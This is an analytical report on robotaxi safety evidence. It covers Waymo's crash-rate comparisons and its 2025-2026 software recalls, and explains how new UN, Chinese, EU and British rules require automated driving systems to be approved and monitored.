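The most detailed published comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covers driving without a human driver up to January 2025 and counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it. It adjusts the human crash rates to match the types of vehicle, road and location in which Waymo operated.

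| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |

Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell by statistically significant amounts. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types. The last interval in the table is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end would be a large improvement.

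Waymo's newer claims are stronger. In June 2026, after more than 170 million miles, it claimed a thirteenfold reduction (about 92%) in crashes with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the figure was 95% by the autumn. Such figures are uncertain because serious crashes are rare. Suppose, for example, that the benchmark predicted 39 serious crashes and the fleet had three. The reduction would be 92%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 98%. Three crashes more or fewer would change the percentage, but the rate would still be much lower than the benchmark.

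One criticism is that Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for minor crashes that people don't report to the police, which makes Waymo look better. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the correction multiplies the human rate by 1.47. Without it, an 80% reduction would become 71%. The objection is fair, but most of the reduction remains without the correction. Counts of airbag deployments depend much less on whether anyone calls the police, and they show about as large a reduction.

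A second objection is that human averages include drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, and old cars with poor brakes. An alert driver in a new car would be a higher standard. The average is the better guide for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but taxi passengers might reasonably compare a robotaxi with a sober professional driver.

Waymo also supplies the mileage and employs the analysts. The crash data come from reports that it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check the crash counts but not the mileage. Insurance claims offer another check on the data. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, the cars had two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 26. The study is less of a check on the analysts, because Waymo took part in it too.

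The objection most relevant to the recalls is that the 2025 benchmark, the strongest evidence for Waymo's safety, covers surface streets, where the freeway failures of 2026 could not have happened. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

### Injuries, and the missing evidence on deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on comparable city streets. The reductions are large and appear in several kinds of crash, and no plausible correction to the human benchmark reverses them.

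There is no comparable evidence for deaths. Even if nobody had died in 170 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. But people have died in at least two crashes that involved a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. If both crashes are counted, the upper bound is 3.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

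Whether they should count depends on how the fatality rate is defined. The national rate counts deaths, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death over both cars' miles. Counting every fatal crash that involves a fleet's cars requires a higher benchmark, because the same collision appears in both cars' records. Excluding crashes that other drivers caused would lower Waymo's count, but the benchmark for human drivers must then make the same exclusion.

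At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have needed another 40 to 57 weeks after June 2026 to reach the 250 to 283 million miles that the simple version of the test requires without a fatal crash. The fleet has grown since, so it could reach that distance sooner. But it has been involved in at least two fatal crashes, so the simple version can no longer be used if it counts every fatal crash involving the fleet.

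Serious injuries partly indicate the risk of deaths, because the same kinds of collisions cause both. If Waymo prevents serious-injury crashes at high speed as well as at low speed, it very probably prevents deaths. This argument is again weakest for freeways, where impacts are faster and Waymo has less experience. A single car that hits a road crew at high speed could kill several people and offset much of the expected reduction in deaths.

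### The recalls, and what Waymo blames

Robotaxi recalls rarely require a garage visit. Waymo sends new software to the cars, which it owns, and files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect and the remedy. These reports are the best public record of what caused the recalls, though the press has sometimes mixed up their figures. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but that number comes from the June filing. Rivers gives the figure in the November documents as 4,488.

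| Defect | Vehicles | Known incidents | Cause according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations | Prediction, which led to a wrong decision to move |
| Entering freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | 13 | Wrong priorities in planning, perception, or both |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | 11 | None given |
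| Not staying stopped for police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | At least one collision | None given, but something blocked the view of the officer |

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but Waymo had also designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. After the September 2025 update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to make room.

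According to Waymo, perception was not at fault, because the car had recognised the bus and was yielding to it. Waymo also says in its filing that the sensors could still detect pedestrians while the car was passing. This is only partly reassuring, because the law requires drivers to wait so that nobody has to rely on spotting a child who runs out from behind a bus.

On 22 September, before any citation, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a school bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and the fix reached all cars between 5 and 17 November. Nobody had been hurt by 2 December, when Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses.

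Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of these five may have involved cars with the old software, because the rollout took until 17 November. But by 20 January 2026 the total had reached 24, according to STN, a trade magazine for school transport. In December 2025, Waymo had rejected a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

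A later incident was caused instead by a remote assistant's error, which the November fix could not have prevented. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. Its software was uncertain about the scene, so the car sensibly asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case and notes that six vehicles passed the bus, so five human drivers did the same.

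On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

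#### Freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

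That "and/or" joins two different problems. A car may fail to recognise cones, which calls for better perception, or it may recognise them but swerve through them to avoid something else, which calls for different priorities. Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, but it leaves both possibilities open for the Bay Area. The remedy addresses both by improving recognition, giving construction zones a higher priority, and slowing the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, so that a car would depend less on reading the signs.

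Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass a highway patrol car deliberately slowing traffic. A spokesman called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide a few days later.

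Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. The company says that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and continue, and it is still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). There were no collisions.

#### Hand signals and floods

The other recall that day did follow a collision. A Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic but did not stay stopped when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It has not named the faulty component, but the description suggests that the car did not retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. If so, the defect is related to the ones in Tempe and San Francisco, where software also lost information it already had.

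In an earlier recall, the fault lay more clearly in the car's planned response than in its detection. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a flooded lane might slow but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA records that, as an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather limits. In ISO's terms, it reduced the operational design domain (ODD), which is often the fastest way to make a car safer.

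A pedestrian-detection score would have revealed little about any of these defects. Only the construction-zone filing attributes the defect even partly to perception.

### Why both records can be true

Most of the recalled behaviour never enters the crash statistics, because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds no crash, however close a child was. The two dozen illegal passes in Austin are therefore not counted. The statistics do include a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, which is investigating, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries.

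Even when a failure does cause crashes, an average can absorb it. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8 everywhere except in work zones. In work zones, which are 0.1% of its miles, it has 40, ten times the human rate. The fleet's overall rate is

0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 40 = 0.84

per million miles. The reduction falls from 80% to 79%. Passengers and other drivers would hardly notice, but for a road worker behind the cones the robotaxi would be ten times as dangerous as a human driver.

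Betschinske and colleagues call the average harm to society "macroscopic" risk and the risk in a single scenario "microscopic" risk. Waymo's crash statistics concern macroscopic risk, and its recalls mostly concern microscopic risk. A regulator has good reasons to care about both, because a low average does not make up for increased risk to people in one place who didn't choose to take part.

The failures also repeat in a way that human mistakes seldom do, because all the cars run the same software. A layout of cones that causes one car to fail will probably cause others to fail too. The 13 incidents in the June filing happened on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Statistically, they are closer to three events than to 13. The formula 3/N assumes independent events, so when failures cluster, a period without any is weaker evidence of safety than the formula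 suggests.

None of this excuses the five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin. But Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one software update, which is impossible with human drivers. That is the main advantage of shared software, so it is fair to expect a failure to stop once it is found.

### What would show that a fix works

The useful denominator for this question is the number of encounters, meaning times when a car came upon a stopped school bus with its signals on. Miles are the wrong unit because a car can drive a million of them at night and in the school holidays without meeting a school bus. If cars passed one such bus in 50 before the fix, then by the rule above, 150 encounters without a pass would show that the rate had fallen, and 1,500 would show that it had fallen at least tenfold. A fleet of thousands of cars could collect these quickly. Waymo knows how many encounters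 its cars have had and could publish the number.

Without a count of encounters, school weeks can serve as a rough substitute. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two school weeks without any would have been 5%, so two such weeks would have been fairly good evidence that the fix worked. But the district recorded five more violations by 20 January. If that period contained six school weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine. At that rate, there would still be a 12% chance of five or fewer, so we cannot conclude from this count that the fix had any effect.

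At the old rate, the probability of ten school weeks without a citation would be about 3 in 10 million. If Waymo's statement about March is right, and the districts have kept checking their cameras, some change has stopped the citations. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could have fallen mainly between November and March, which would mean that the first fix was inadequate and a later change was effective. But citations would also have stopped if Waymo had kept its cars away from school routes, and data on encounters would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

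Incidents should be counted from outside records as well as the cars' own, because software that doesn't recognise a closed lane may not record entering one. School buses carry their own cameras, and highway departments know which lanes they closed and when. Matching those records with the routes of Waymo's cars would reveal incidents that the cars missed, and would also give the number of encounters with school buses and closed lanes.

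The definition of a failure also matters, because it is easier to show that a narrowly defined defect is gone. NHTSA opened its case in 2025 over a car that "failed to stop and remain stopped" (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's fix dealt with cars that moved off too early. Even if that fix worked perfectly, cars could still pass buses for other reasons, as one did after the remote assistant's wrong answer. Similarly, Waymo filed separate recalls for construction zones and closed lanes, while California saw "recurring incursions". For people on the road, the relevant test is whether cars still enter places they should keep out of.

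Before release, developers can replay the recorded incidents through the new software and stage new ones. Waymo tested its cars around the Austin district's buses in December 2025. As with test images, an independent team should withhold some of the incidents from the engineers who design the fix. Testers should also check whether the fix creates new hazards. For example, a car that slows whenever it suspects a construction zone will sometimes slow when there isn't one, and a lorry close behind could hit it.

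A gradual rollout allows a comparison between cars with and without a software fix. For 12 days in November 2025, some of Waymo's cars had the new software and others the old. If Waymo assigned updates at random and counted encounters in both groups, it could separate the effect of the fix from the effects of school holidays, new routes and changes in policing. But once the risk is serious, leaving half the fleet on the old software is hard to justify, and restricting the service is the better choice.

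Testing a fix also takes time, because dangerous scenes arrive irregularly. If a confusing lane closure appears near the fleet about once a month, there is a 37% chance of a month without incident even if nothing has improved, and a 5% chance of three such months in a row. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and the incidents in the November filing start on 1 October, 14 weeks later. If the fleet had no incidents in those 14 weeks, it would have passed a three-month test just before incidents resumed. New software, new routes or different roadworks could each explain their return. A developer therefore has to keep counting incidents after the fix appears to have worked, and decide in advance how many would make it take the cars off the freeway again.

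## The first binding rules: UN Regulation 185 and China's GB 44721

Waymo's recalls all concerned cars already on the road, because US federal law does not require anyone to approve an automated driving system (ADS) before it carries passengers. UN Regulation 185 and China's national standard GB 44721-2026 both require a manufacturer to convince an authority that its ADS is safe enough before selling the car. Narrower binding rules already existed for automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157) and, in the EU, for fully automated vehicles. The new rules cover nearly every Level 3 or Level 4 system, in whatever operational design domain (ODD) the manufacturer defines.

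### What is binding, and from when

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

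After the June vote, Regulation 185 still had to go through an objection period before it could enter into force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and will enter into force the same day, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that date.

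China published GB 44721 on 30 July as well. This mandatory standard replaces a recommended one from 2024. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulations, lists one starting date for new vehicle types and another for all types.

| Text | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Binds members of the 1958 agreement that apply it | About 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
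| GTR 26 | Template for national law | Depends on each country |
| GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory in China | 1 July 2027 for new types, 1 July 2028 for all types |

### What a manufacturer has to show

The two UN texts share their technical content. UN News (2026) and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describe the main duties:

- The ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk.
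- The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is a set of company processes for finding and reducing risks over the whole life of the ADS.
- It must present a safety case for the ADS.
- It must combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that its test environments are credible.
- It must monitor the cars in service and report safety-related incidents.
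- Each car must store data that authorities can use to investigate incidents.

None of these duties sets a minimum detection rate for pedestrians. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the draft GTR's safety-case approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), in its comments on the draft, summarises the perception duty as "detection and response to relevant objects and events". Including response is sensible after the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, in which both cars detected the pedestrian but responded badly.

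The January draft also contained a stricter clause, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" (quoted in Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). The Alliance, an American industry group, objects that no driving system can meet an absolute ban, because sensors can be blocked, people behave unpredictably, and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. The clause covers only collisions that the ADS causes, which partly meets the objection, since a car that cannot stop for someone who leaps in front of it has arguably not caused the collision. Cause is harder to settle in fog, where the manufacturer can blame the weather and a critic can reply that the car could have slowed down.

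Another draft clause requires the car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". In the Cruise crash, the car registered a collision, stopped, and then moved off with a woman underneath it. The clause would have required it to stay where it was, whether or not it detected her. The Alliance points out that help may take a long time to arrive in some places, which is true, but the usual consequence of waiting is a blocked lane.

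The drafters' main decision on AI was to treat it like any other technology. They described the GTR as "performance based and technology neutral", so a neural network is subject to the same requirements as hand-written rules. The draft did include a statement on the use of AI. In December 2025, carmakers' and suppliers' associations proposed clarifying that statement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

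### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The benchmark leaves manufacturers a lot of room to interpret it. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. The proposal allows different approaches, some based on a reference driver and others on behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under a related proposal, no single approach is presumed better.

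The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a human is driving at 50 km/h in fog that hides a pedestrian until the car is 25 metres away. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h. An automated car at the same speed detects the pedestrian only at 17 metres, but it reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard. It hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h, which makes it safer than this reference driver.

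But a careful driver slows down in fog, and at 39 km/h the human would have stopped in time. If the manufacturer compares the automated car with a careful driver, the car fails because it was driving too fast for the distance at which it could detect people.

Industry and consumer groups both dislike this vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that nobody can currently quantify the comparison and that regulators should instead develop measurable criteria for specific scenarios. Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It also reports that 59% of American adults strongly support a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% support it somewhat. Such a test would check that a car detects and responds to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would.

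### The evidence for a pedestrian in fog

If a manufacturer applies for approval of a Level 4 car whose detector sometimes misses pedestrians in fog, the assessor should first check whether the car's operational design domain (ODD) includes such fog.

If the ODD includes fog with 100 metres of visibility, the manufacturer has to show in the safety case how far away the car detects pedestrians in such fog, and that it drives slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the ODD ends at 200 metres of visibility, the manufacturer needs evidence that the car can measure visibility and stop safely before the fog becomes too thick. The draft GTR covers this second case in its requirements for the limits of the ODD, where the car may have to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. A car with a poor detector but a good fog monitor could therefore gain approval for clear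 weather.

Driving in real fog provides too little evidence by itself. By the rule of three described earlier, a manufacturer needs 3,000 encounters in fog without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 kilometres and 1% of its driving is in fog (both figures are invented), it would have to drive 30 million kilometres to have that many encounters. Testing on a track with artificial fog and dummies is faster, but the dummies will not reproduce many of the kinds of clothing, posture and movement seen in real pedestrians.

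Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulation, so the rules on its credibility matter. For perception, a simulation is credible if the detector makes about the same errors in simulated fog as in real fog. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 200 pedestrians (5%) on real foggy roads, but only 2% in similar simulated scenes. The 95% interval for the real rate is about 3% to 9%. The simulated rate falls below it, so the simulation is probably too easy. More simulated runs would measure the simulated rate more precisely, but would not bring it closer to the real one.

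The rates can also agree by accident. If the real detector misses people in dark coats and the simulated one misses people far away, matching 5% rates are no evidence that the simulation works. Developers need to recreate individual recorded scenes in the simulator and check whether the detector fails in the same scenes. SMIRK's developers could not do this because they had no real road scenes to compare with their simulated ones.

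The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the draft's credibility rules "extremely prescriptive" because some of them cover the qualifications of staff who use the simulation tools. It also objects that the draft does not define how much validation is "sufficient". The first complaint has some merit, since a qualified engineer can still build a bad fog model. The lack of a definition is also a real gap, but a fixed number of simulated runs would not fill it, because the amount of validation needed depends on how closely the simulation matches the road and how rare the failure has to be.

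Proposed guidance on the UN rules addresses some of these points. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the road users in a manufacturer's tests should represent a broad range of the behaviour and characteristics found in the ODD, and manufacturers should provide statistical significance calculations. In the fog example, manufacturers would include children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing, and state how many encounters with each group the results cover.

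### Reporting after approval

Monitoring continues once the car is in service. According to Consumer Reports, the draft GTR includes three kinds of report: prompt notifications of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks the thresholds are too low. One is an injury that needs "medical attention", which could mean buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is damage that requires a tow truck, which an automated car can need after a minor bump to a sensor. The group would prefer the thresholds that American manufacturers already use for crash reports.

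For learned perception, these thresholds can also be too high. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in fog and the pedestrian jumps back, nobody is injured and the car drives on, so neither threshold triggers a report. Yet such near misses reveal functional insufficiencies before anyone is killed.

Safety performance indicators could help. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested two simple indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), while time to collision had an AUROC of 0.832.

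In our example, both indicators would miss any pedestrian the car never detects, because the car can calculate its distance only from pedestrians it has detected. A better indicator for fog would be the distance at which the car first detected each pedestrian. If that distance is often shorter than the car's stopping distance, the manufacturer has a warning without waiting for an injury. To find pedestrians the car never detects, the manufacturer still needs an independent source, such as a second sensor channel or a person reviewing a sample of recordings.

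Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report their mileage and whether the car was outside its ODD, had a system failure or received remote assistance. Crash counts alone cannot show whether a fleet is improving. Mileage also has limits, as Waymo's school bus incidents showed. For this failure, the most useful figure would be the number of encounters with pedestrians in fog.

### What China adds

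GB 44721 covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, except automatic parking. Its benchmark, a competent and attentive human driver, is similar to the UN's. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the Chinese rule builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

The most important difference is who tests the car. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety dossier for the product, and confirmatory tests by a third party. These tests combine simulation, proving grounds and public roads, and follow separate companion standards. According to Consumer Reports, the draft GTR only provides for the possibility of confirmatory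 tests.

For the pedestrian in fog, the two rules would call for roughly this evidence:

| Stage | UN Regulation 185 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Audit of whether the company searches for dangers such as fog and acts on what it finds | Review of the company's safety capability |
| Safety argument | Safety case with detection distances, speed limits and the performance of the fog monitor | Safety dossier with similar evidence, plus compliance with requirements for specific scenarios |
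| Tests | The manufacturer's simulation, track and road results, with possible tests by the authority | The manufacturer's own tests, plus simulation, track and road tests by a third party |
| After sale | Incident reports and periodic reports on trends | Continued safety management, with the ministry's rules on data logging and incidents still in preparation |

If a Level 4 car has to stop driving itself, GB 44721 requires it to come to a halt in a safe area, at the roadside or within its lane, depending on how serious the failure is, and to switch on its hazard lights. A Level 3 car must make a similar manoeuvre if its user fails to take over, and must be able to change lanes as part of it. In thick fog, other drivers may notice a car stopped in its lane too late. A good dossier would therefore show that the car usually recognises the fog early enough to reach the roadside.

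Failing a third-party test is stronger evidence about a car than passing one. Suppose the tester puts a dummy in the road in fog 20 times and the car must stop each time. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 would still pass 36% of the time, and one that misses one in 100 would pass 82% of the time. A pass therefore rules out a detector that misses most pedestrians in fog, but it does not establish a low miss rate. If the dossier claims one miss in 10,000, however, a single failure is strong evidence against the claim, because at that rate the chance of any failure in 20 runs would be only 0.2%.

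This works best if the manufacturer does not know the exact scenes in advance. Otherwise, it could train the detector on the same dummy in the same kind of fog. Independent testers in the stop-sign example withheld their images for this reason.

### Arguments against pass marks

The most contested decision in the UN rules is to rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, described them this way to the World Forum in March 2026.

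With a pass mark, manufacturers know when they have complied, and two assessors should reach the same result. It also makes it harder for a persuasive author to hide weak evidence. The main argument against a pass mark is that no list of tests can cover every situation on an open road. Developers will also design for the listed scenes. A required detection rate can also be too strict for one car and too lax for another, which is how ISO defended leaving thresholds out of ISO/PAS 8800.

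The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants objective, measurable criteria but says they are still a matter of research. It also opposes much of the alternative, arguing that requirements for safety management systems and safety cases regulate a company's internal processes without establishing a minimum level of safety performance. If regulators followed both parts of this advice now, they would have little to assess. The group nevertheless supported adoption of the GTR.

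The most defensible arrangement is to use fixed tests to exclude cars with obvious weaknesses, such as failing to stop for a dummy in moderate fog, and then a safety case to address the rarer failures that those tests cannot measure. China's rule comes closer to this than the UN's, though its value will depend on how demanding the companion tests are.

### Can authorities judge the argument?

A safety case protects the public only if someone competent can reject it. To assess the fog evidence, an authority needs people who understand optics, neural networks, simulation and statistics, and who know that an average precision of 0.90 does not mean a detection rate of 90%. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess an ADS across complex real scenes. Consumer Reports fears that nobody independent will examine the argument, which would make the safety case a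 manufacturer's "unreviewed self-attestation".

Mutual recognition makes this more important. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to authorities receiving an approval from another country. Britain explained that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A manufacturer could obtain approval from one authority and sell the car in countries that have never examined its safety case. It would have an incentive to apply wherever the assessors are most lenient, and one weak authority could allow a poor detector onto roads in many countries.

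A check by a second country would be slower but could find errors that the first country missed. Commenting on an EU draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly argued that an audit is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules, and it wanted tests on that country's roads. The same argument applies to perception, since a detector may perform worse on unfamiliar signs, clothing or vehicles.

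Many carmakers buy their driving systems from suppliers, so Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the car, as it can with tyres or lamps. This would avoid reassessing the same software for every car that uses it. But a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Their paper, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, suggests validating the system in vehicles even if it has its own approval. This validation is essential for perception because a camera produces different images when it is mounted at a different height or behind a different windscreen.

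### Requirements that nobody has to assess

Britain has also found a problem in the wording of Regulation 185. Sections 6 and 7 contain the requirements, and section 8 sets out how authorities should assess them. In a paper of 30 September 2026, Britain identified requirements with no specific assessment clause, assessment clauses with no matching requirement, and cases where the two do not correspond directly. It asked whether to keep section 8, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or delete it.

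If a requirement has no matching assessment clause, one authority may demand thorough evidence while another accepts a sentence in the safety case. A manufacturer may also have to prove something the regulation does not require, if an assessment clause has no matching requirement. Either mismatch could cause disputes about the fog example, even if both sides agreed on the detector's performance.

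A separate list of issues includes duplicated assessment and testing, overlaps between validation and safety management, and open questions about how to describe the ODD (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). The description matters for fog because an ODD that excludes "dense fog" is harder to test than one that excludes visibility below 200 metres, which an assessor can measure.

Official guidance could resolve some of these problems, but it will probably arrive after the regulation takes effect. The World Forum received a version of the guidance in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date. Regulation 185 could enter into force some weeks earlier. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments to both UN texts, and a new series of workshops on applying them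 began on 15 October.

### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

Regulation 185 requires a company to manage safety, and older UN rules require it to manage cybersecurity and software updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a fourth management system, for AI. It would cover a model's data, development, verification, validation, changes and monitoring in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal would regulate AI through a company's processes rather than through technical requirements for each product.

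For the missed pedestrian, an auditor could check whether the company records how much fog its training data contain, tests every new model on the same foggy scenes, and investigates reports of missed people. These checks would add to an ordinary safety audit, which may not look closely at how a company collects and labels images. The auditor could also find labelling gaps shared by the training and test data, which a test on those data would miss.

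The weaker part of the proposal is its aim to avoid both product-specific AI tests and renewed approval of updated models. An audit can confirm that a company tests its models, but not that any particular model is good. For example, Waymo's September 2025 update introduced a defect in how its cars treated stopped school buses that the company's processes did not catch before release.

The aim also conflicts with a UN paper on AI in vehicles that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under that paper, retraining creates a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before the manufacturer distributes it under the UN rules on software updates. Requiring full approval for every small change would be slow and could delay repairs that save lives. A reasonable compromise would let an audited company release minor updates after repeating a fixed set of tests, but require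 renewed approval when an update changes the ODD or worsens any safety-related result.

The UN's working group on AI is preparing a reference document that covers some of the same topics, but progress has been slower than planned. In June 2026, the World Forum extended the group's mandate by a year so that it could submit a formal document in June 2027. In July, the group's chairs backed reworking the draft to fix structural shortcomings and separate core concepts from particular implementations.

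An outline of the reworked draft from August lists AI risks in specification, data, training, verification and operation. It draws practices for managing them from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UN rules, and one annex gives example uses, including perception (GlobalAutoRegs). Proposed additions include methods for assessing scenario coverage and the risk that a car receives corrupted data from roadside sensors. Papers for the World Forum are due twelve weeks before a session, so the group has until about the end of March. It planned meetings in Tokyo in October, online in November and in Washington in January. The practices will be illustrative, so the document may help an authority ask better questions about a detector but will not set criteria the detector must meet to pass. Regulators are also discussing whether end-to-end driving models need special provisions.

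### The EU, Britain and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) established the EU's own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, which combines a document review with tests. The Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system, so that manufacturers would need approval under that regulation to sell Level 3 and higher systems there. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, do not apply directly to systems in cars that need type approval. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A pedestrian detector therefore does not need a separate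 certificate under the AI Act, but future vehicle rules may require similar evidence.

Britain helped draft the UN texts, and Gardner expects it to use them for technical approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds British requirements for authorising a vehicle as self-driving, licensing operators and supervising cars in use. The government still has to write much of the detailed law. Under this arrangement, a manufacturer could use the same fog evidence for technical approval and for British authorisation, but an international approval alone would not allow the car to drive itself on British roads.

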